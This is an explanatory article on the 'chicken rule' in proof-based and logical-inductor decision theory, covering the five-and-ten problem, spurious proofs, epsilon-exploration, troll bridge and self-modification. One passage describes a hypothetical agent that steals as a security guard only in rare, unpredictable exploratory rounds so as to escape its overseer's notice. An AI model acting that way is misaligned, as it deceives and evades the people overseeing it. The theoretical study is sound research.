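An agent can give an action a positive probability and still estimate its consequences unreliably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because it would then be malfunctioning in other ways too. The conditional probability is defined, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a working agent went right.

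Small probabilities also magnify errors, as *Musings on Exploration* points out. To estimate the payoff of taking the ten, the agent divides the part of its expected payoff that comes from cases where it takes the ten by the probability of taking it. If that probability is 0.5, the correct calculation is 5 / 0.5 = 10, and an error of 0.01 in the 5 changes the result by only 0.02. If the probability is 0.001, the correct calculation is 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, and the same error in the 0.01 could change the result to 0.

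The threshold version of the rule, which *Troll Bridge* calls "epsilon-chicken", therefore makes the agent take any action whose probability is below some small number ε. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes it as the analogue of the chicken rule for agents that use a logical inductor. A logical inductor is a program that works like a betting market, in which traders bet on mathematical statements and the prices serve as probabilities that improve over time.

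Garrabrant first considers an agent without the rule that faces the five-or-ten problem repeatedly. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the five yields 5 and that taking the ten yields 0, so the agent takes the five. The bet about the ten is void whenever the agent doesn't take the ten. The trader therefore never loses money and can make the same bets in the next round, so the agent may keep taking the five forever.

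The threshold version adds two lines before the comparison:

```
if P(A() = 5) < ε:   return 5
if P(A() = 10) < ε:  return 10
return the action with the higher expected payoff
```

Suppose ε is 0.01, and the market gives taking the ten a probability of 0.002 and an expected payoff of 0. The second line makes the agent take the ten. It gets 10, and the trader who bet on 0 loses money. After enough such rounds, the expected payoff of the ten rises above 5, and the agent normally takes the ten. When the probability of taking the five then falls below ε, for example to 0.008, the first line makes the agent take the five. If this happens in 1% of rounds, the agent averages 0.99×10 + 0.01×5 = 9.95 per round, compared with 5 for the agent without the rule.

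The rate stays near ε because the market learns to predict the agent. If the probability of taking the five stayed below 0.01, the agent would take the five every time, and traders could profit by betting on the five. If the probability stayed well above 0.01, the agent would keep taking the ten, and traders could profit by betting against the five. *What Would I Do* (2020), a short talk by Garrabrant, uses the same mechanism in place of a coin flip. A program that goes left when it assigns going left a probability below ½, and goes right otherwise, becomes unpredictable to the market.

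### Exploration that really happens

Learning programs often try actions at random so that they can find out what those actions lead to. *Troll Bridge* connects this practice to the chicken rule in a series of small steps:

| Clause | Does the agent ever act on it? |
|---|---|
| If S proves A()≠a, take a | No, if S is sound |
| If P(A=a)=0, take a | No, if the agent's logic is sound and only refuted statements have a probability of 0 |
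| If P(A=a)<ε, take a | Yes, in roughly a fraction ε of rounds |
| With probability ε, take a at random | Yes, in roughly a fraction ε of rounds |

The last two clauses differ mainly in where the randomness comes from. The threshold rule uses the agent's own uncertainty, while random exploration uses an outside source. Demski and Garrabrant recommend the threshold rule for implementing exploration, because exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. An agent that knew it was not about to explore could treat its ordinary choices as a separate case and ignore what it had learned by exploring.

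The first two rules can work without ever firing, but the threshold rule has to fire. After Garrabrant's talk, one listener called it a shame that accurate beliefs depend on an odd clause that the agent would only pretend to follow. Garrabrant agreed that the clause was "awful" but said the agent was not pretending, since it would act on the clause with probability ε.

A commenter on Garrabrant's 2017 post asked whether it would be enough to make the market assign each action a probability of at least ε before every decision. Eisenstat replied that it would not. A bet on the payoff of taking the ten is refunded if the agent takes the five, however likely the ten seemed beforehand. A trader with a false belief about the ten therefore loses money only if the agent sometimes takes it.

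This makes the threshold rule dangerous when a single mistake is irreversible. *Musings on Exploration* gives launching a nuclear arsenal as an example of what an agent should not explore. One reply was that an agent can learn mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, so few would ever make an irreversible mistake. The author answered that the standard version still explores infinitely often, so learning from others would not make the agent explore less.

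Nor can the agent simply let ε shrink quickly. In the discussion of *What Would I Do*, a reader suggested setting ε to 1/2ⁿ in round n. The reply was that even 1/n fails, because traders can concentrate on a very sparse set of rounds. Suppose going left is the better action. In those rounds, three traders can together prevent the agent from discovering this:

- A trader with almost all the money bets that going left yields 0. The agent never goes left in these rounds, so this bet is always void.
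- Another trader keeps the probability of going left just above 1/n, so the clause does not fire. This trader loses a little each time, but the total loss is limited because the rounds are so sparse.
- A third trader keeps the expected payoff of going right slightly above 0, also at a limited total cost.

The agent can still explore in a shrinking share of all rounds, as long as it explores infinitely often in every set of rounds that a program can quickly identify.

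### Learning from exceptional behaviour

An agent that explores learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action regularly. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Stealing might benefit the agent if it does so only as rare exploration, because the interviewer may be unable to predict the theft or may not think a one-off anomaly deserves punishment. But the interviewer would not hire an agent that planned to steal regularly.

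Garrabrant shows the same problem in a variant of Newcomb's problem, where the agent receives the money it takes plus a bonus of 100 times the probability that the market gave to its taking the five. (The original divides all payoffs by 1,000.) With ε again at 0.01, the payoffs are:

| Probability of taking the five | Agent takes the five | Agent takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
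| 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

An agent that usually takes the five gets 104, but when it explores and takes the ten, it gets 109. The bonus is the same because the market had not predicted that the agent would explore in that round. The agent learns that the ten is worth 5 more and starts taking it regularly. The market's predictions then shift to the ten, and the agent ends up with 11 in most rounds. By then, exploring the five yields only 6, so the agent has no reason to switch back.

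For similar reasons, such an agent learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent cannot predict the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent benefits from them. But when the agent defects regularly, the opponent defects too.

In a version of the bridge problem where the troll also punishes exploration, an agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time and earn 10 each time. According to *Troll Bridge*, it eventually notices the proof by Löb's theorem and stops crossing. *Musings on Exploration* calls this an unfair test, since a similar troll could punish almost any method of exploration.

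### Is approximation to blame?

In a comment on Garrabrant's 2017 post, Slepnev noted that an idealised prover needs no explicit chicken rule because the best-first search has the same effect. He suggested that the five-or-ten failure might therefore come from the approximation rather than from the ideal theory that a logical inductor approximates.

Eisenstat agreed that ideas from provability can solve Garrabrant's example. The logical inductor would have to follow the basic rules of logic and assign probability 1 to everything already proved. Once it had a proof that taking the ten yields 10, no trader could keep the expected payoff at 0 while the action had a positive probability.

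But Eisenstat said the example was only an illustration. The research was aimed at problems in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action yields and has to generalise from earlier cases. A best-first search would find nothing to act on in such problems. Eisenstat thought it would be interesting to carry over more ideas from the proof-based agents, but expected these problems to need new ones.

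## An agent that could delete the rule: is it an arbitrary patch?

*Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent able to rewrite its own program would eventually remove its exploration step, because exploration can be catastrophic. The chicken rule is also an exception to the agent's normal way of choosing, so the agent might want to remove the rule too. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is unclear whether an agent would delete the rule if it could.

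In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls such an agent reflectively consistent if it approves of building a successor that thinks as it does, and reflectively stable if it would build only such successors. A satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, is consistent but not stable. It would be content to build either another satisficer or a maximiser, since the results of both would be good enough.

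There is a simple case for deleting the rule. If S is sound, the rule never fires, so the agent seems to lose nothing without it. If S is unsound, the rule may make the agent take a terrible action without looking at the payoffs. S cannot prove that this won't happen, because that would require proving its own consistency.

The argument for keeping the rule is that it prevents spurious proofs that would mislead the agent and, unlike exploration, does so without ever being triggered. One defender of the rule argued that an agent could see this and would keep the rule so that it could continue reasoning about its alternatives.

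### Keep or delete: a worked example

Suppose an agent with the explicit rule chooses whether its successor will have the rule, and the successor then faces the five-or-ten problem. Both use PA and a provability oracle. For each action, a successor without the rule keeps the first payoff it can prove, checking in the order that leads to the self-fulfilling proof. PA proves that this successor takes the five, and therefore that deleting the rule gives a payoff of 5.

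A successor with the rule takes the ten, but PA cannot prove this outright, because in some models of PA the rule fires and the successor takes the five. The agent needs only the conditional "if I keep the rule, I get 10". Suppose it checks "keep" before "delete", and its successor checks the ten before the five:

1. In models where PA counts as inconsistent, the rule fires on the first action of each list. The agent keeps the rule, and its successor takes the ten.
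2. In models where PA counts as consistent but PA+Con(PA) does not, the rule fires on the second action. The agent deletes the rule, so the conditional is true.
3. In all other models, the rule does not fire, and a successor that has it takes the ten.

The conditional is true in every model, so PA proves it. The agent compares 10 with 5 and keeps the rule.

Now suppose the agent checks "delete" first. In the models of case 2, it keeps the rule and its successor takes the five dollars, so PA cannot prove a payoff of 10 for keeping the rule. PA could only prove a payoff of 5, which would produce a tie. If the agent breaks ties by deleting the rule, a proof of "if I keep the rule, I get 5" would make that statement true in every model. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the statement, and the agent deletes the rule and gets five dollars. If the agent breaks ties by keeping the rule, the same proof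 would lead it to keep the rule and get ten dollars, making the statement false. PA therefore has no such proof if it is sound, and the agent breaks down because it has no provable payoff for keeping the rule.

So the agent may keep the rule, delete it or fail to decide, depending on a tie-break and the order of two lists. This supports Benson-Tilsen's conclusion that the matter is unclear.

The agent does better if the alternative is a successor that searches from the best outcome down, starting with the ten. PA proves that this successor takes the ten, so the agent can replace the explicit rule without losing money. But the best-first search has the same effect as the rule, so deleting the rule would not remove its protection.

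In the later *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies self-modification more generally, examining which properties agents keep when they can modify themselves and sketching basic results for several versions of UDT. Those results concern agents that maximise expected utility, so they do not directly settle what an agent that acts on proofs would do.

### Does the agent sabotage its self-knowledge?

Benson-Tilsen also finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. The discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* includes a case where this could harm the agent. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift to town only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him on arrival. A reader asked whether an agent that finds itself in town could prove that it will pay.

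Suppose the driver is never wrong, and the agent adds to S the axiom that it has reached town. S then proves that the agent pays, and therefore that it does not refuse, so the rule makes the agent refuse. The driver would have foreseen this and left the agent in the desert.

The agent can avoid this by not adding the observation to S, which is how an updateless agent is meant to reason. It considers what follows if its algorithm pays in town and if its algorithm refuses. S can prove that paying leads to a rescue and refusing does not, without proving which one the agent will choose. The rule therefore harms an agent that treats everything it sees as an axiom, but an updateless agent can have the rule and still be rescued.

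The knowledge that the rule takes away is also less valuable than it may seem. Without the rule, the agent in the five-or-ten problem can prove that it takes the five, but this theorem is true only because the agent acts on spurious proofs. With the rule, the agent can no longer prove this, but it gets five dollars more and can still prove what each action leads to. A best-first agent that considers the ten first can even prove that it will take the ten, so an agent can sometimes predict its own action and still choose well.

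### Is it a hack?

Critics have called the rule a hack because it prevents one kind of contradiction without explaining what "if I took the ten" should mean. In its defence, people who did not know about the rule have reached the same idea in other ways.

*A simple approach to 5-and-10* (2018) considers an agent that looks for a function f from actions to payoffs such that S proves U()=f(A()). If the agent used the first such function it found, it might pick the spurious one, which assigns 5 to the five and 0 to the ten. Instead, it collects every provable function, gives each action the highest payoff any of them assigns it, and takes the action with the highest result. The correct function is among them, so the ten is worth at least 10. The agent would therefore take the five only if some provable function assigned the five at least 10. But it would then get 5, so S would have proved a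 falsehood.

Slepnev replied that the author had reinvented the 2011 agent. The author answered that the new agent did not seem to need the chicken rule, and Slepnev agreed that the explicit rule was unnecessary. The new agent still has the rule's effect, because if S proved that the agent does not take an action, S would also prove every function that differs from the correct one only in the value it gives that action, so the action would look as good as possible.

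The algorithm based on Rosser's trick in *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) is another rediscovery, this time of the explicit rule.

Attempts to do without the rule have also led back to it. One proposal was that the agent should always allow for some probability p of taking the ten and prove its payoff as a function of p. In the ordinary five-or-ten problem, this function is 5+5p. A critic then added a twin with the same source code and a checker that pays both of them 0 if they act differently:

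1. The agent can prove that it and its twin act alike, which gives the function 5+5p.
2. Suppose it can also prove that the twin takes the five. It then gets 5 with probability 1−p and 0 otherwise, which gives 5−5p.
3. The proposal did not cover conflicting functions, so the critic assumed that the agent takes the five by default.
4. The twin does the same. A proof that the twin takes the five would therefore make the twin take the five, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

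The critic suggested that when functions conflict, the agent could take an action on which they disagree. This is very similar to the chicken rule, and the critic thought it would make the rest of the proposal unnecessary.

These rediscoveries are evidence that the rule is a natural answer to the problem, but not that the problem is well posed. Everyone involved started from agents that act on proofs about themselves, and most were writing for the same website. Benson-Tilsen's result that playing chicken is "the only way to win" is stronger evidence, but it depends on the same starting point. Slepnev himself had reservations about that starting point in 2018. He said the world looks more like a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules) than a formula of provability logic, and that decision theories need to work in such a world.

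The charge that the chicken rule is a hack would be more convincing if there were a more principled remedy. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes that the agent imagine a modified version of itself, which makes a given choice in the present situation and otherwise behaves as before, and then work out what U returns for that version. The modified version's choice is fixed, so there is no self-fulfilling proof about it. A commenter replied that this is basically causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, and that it might fail on problems UDT was meant to solve.

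The post's author concedes a failure of this kind. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates only if its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. The imagined agent that always cooperates does not meet this condition, so the opponent defects against it. The real agent then expects defection whatever it does, and defects. The proposal explains what "if I took the ten" means, but loses some of the cooperation that agents can achieve by proving things about themselves.

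In 2011 a reader of Slepnev's post suggested a compromise that would let the agent know its decision in advance. The agent would first prove which calls in U return the same output as its own program, then replace those calls with a constant and choose the constant with the best result. This would cover copies with renamed variables. The reply was that this would work if every step was valid, but the step of checking all the calls was doubtful.

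### A picture of the number five

Another critic argued that the rule does not even prevent all spurious proofs. The critic imagined an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time. Someone might prove from scans of the agent's brain that it will picture 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. They could also prove that if it chooses 10, it pictures 10. Choosing 10 would then mean picturing both numbers, which is impossible, so they could prove that choosing 10 yields any payoff at all. The critic concluded that the rule does not help, since nobody has proved anything about the action itself.

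But S can combine the same two facts into a proof about the action:

1. S proves that the agent pictures 5 and not 10.
2. S proves that if A()=10, the agent pictures 10.
3. S therefore proves A()≠10.

A sound S cannot prove both what the picture shows and the link between the picture and the choice, because the oracle agent would respond to those proofs by taking the ten.

The critic's second example replaces the picture with a perfect predictor. If S proves that the predictor predicts the agent will take the five, and that it would predict the ten if the agent took the ten, then S again proves A()≠10. A sound S therefore cannot prove both.

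The objection would be stronger against an agent that searches only proofs of limited length if the agent could find the spurious payoff but miss the disproof. Suppose the two facts have proofs of 120 and 80 symbols. Deriving A()=10 → U()=0 from them might take another 15 symbols, and deriving A()≠10 takes about as many, because both derivations use the same contradiction. An agent that checks all proofs of up to 250 symbols for a disproof will find it, so the small margin suggested in 2023 is enough here.

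The objection does succeed against an agent whose search is unsystematic. One commenter pointed out that a theorem prover that tries proofs at random might never prove "I take the five" but might prove "I take the five and 1+1=2". It could use the second statement to complete the self-fulfilling argument without triggering the rule. The rule therefore has to cover both the statements the agent has proved and their simple consequences.

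The critic's broader complaint, that the rule does not say how to construct counterfactuals, is still correct. For example, in Fallenstein's universe S is sound and no facts contradict each other, yet S proves a payoff that no agent could receive.

### A false axiom about a button

If the agent instead receives the brain scan as an axiom, S proves A()≠10 whether or not the scan is right, and the agent takes the ten. The mistake is profitable in that example, but it might not be in others.

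Suppose an agent can press a button, which costs a million dollars, or leave it alone, which costs nothing. With PA as its proof system S, the agent compares −1,000,000 with 0 and leaves the button alone. To be safe, its designer adds the axiom "I will not press the button" to S. The agent then asks the oracle whether S proves A()≠press. The axiom is itself a one-line proof, so the oracle answers yes and the agent presses the button. It does so wherever pressing appears in its list of actions, and an agent with a limited proof search would find the proof at once.

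A false axiom about the payoff can have the same effect. Suppose the designer exaggerates the danger by adding the axiom that pressing the button costs two million dollars. S can still prove from the text of U that pressing it costs one million. The two payoffs conflict, so S proves A()≠press, and the chicken rule then makes the agent press the button.

*Threatening to do the impossible* includes a joke version of the rule for humans that shows the same danger. A person considers each option in turn, and if they conclude "I definitely would not do this", they must do it immediately. It advises people to choose a set of acceptable options beforehand, since someone who concludes that they would never scream as loudly as possible in public would otherwise have to scream. The same precaution works for the agent. If the designer removes the button from the program's list of actions, the rule never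 checks it, and "I will not press the button" is true and harmless.

Removing the rule instead does not reliably protect the agent. Suppose two agents without the rule each store the first payoff they can prove for each action. One first tries to prove each action's true payoff. The other first tries to prove that each action has the lowest possible payoff, −1,000,000, and breaks ties by taking the last action on its list, which is the button.

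| Agent | Without the axiom | With the axiom "I will not press the button" |
|---|---|---|
| Has the chicken rule | Leaves the button alone | Presses it |
| No rule, looks for the true payoff first | Leaves the button alone | Leaves the button alone |
| No rule, looks for the lowest payoff first | Presses it | Presses it |

The axiom is true for the agent in the second row, and PA already proves it. The agent in the third row presses the button even without a false axiom, because an agent that starts every search at the lowest payoff always takes the last action on its list.

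An agent that obeys proofs about its own actions is also vulnerable, even if all its axioms are true. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) observes that if a proof that the agent will take an action makes the agent take it, then Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. The agent then takes the action whether an adversary shows it the proof or it finds the proof itself. The chicken rule protects an agent from such self-fulfilling theorems, but it requires the designer to keep false statements about the agent's actions out of S.
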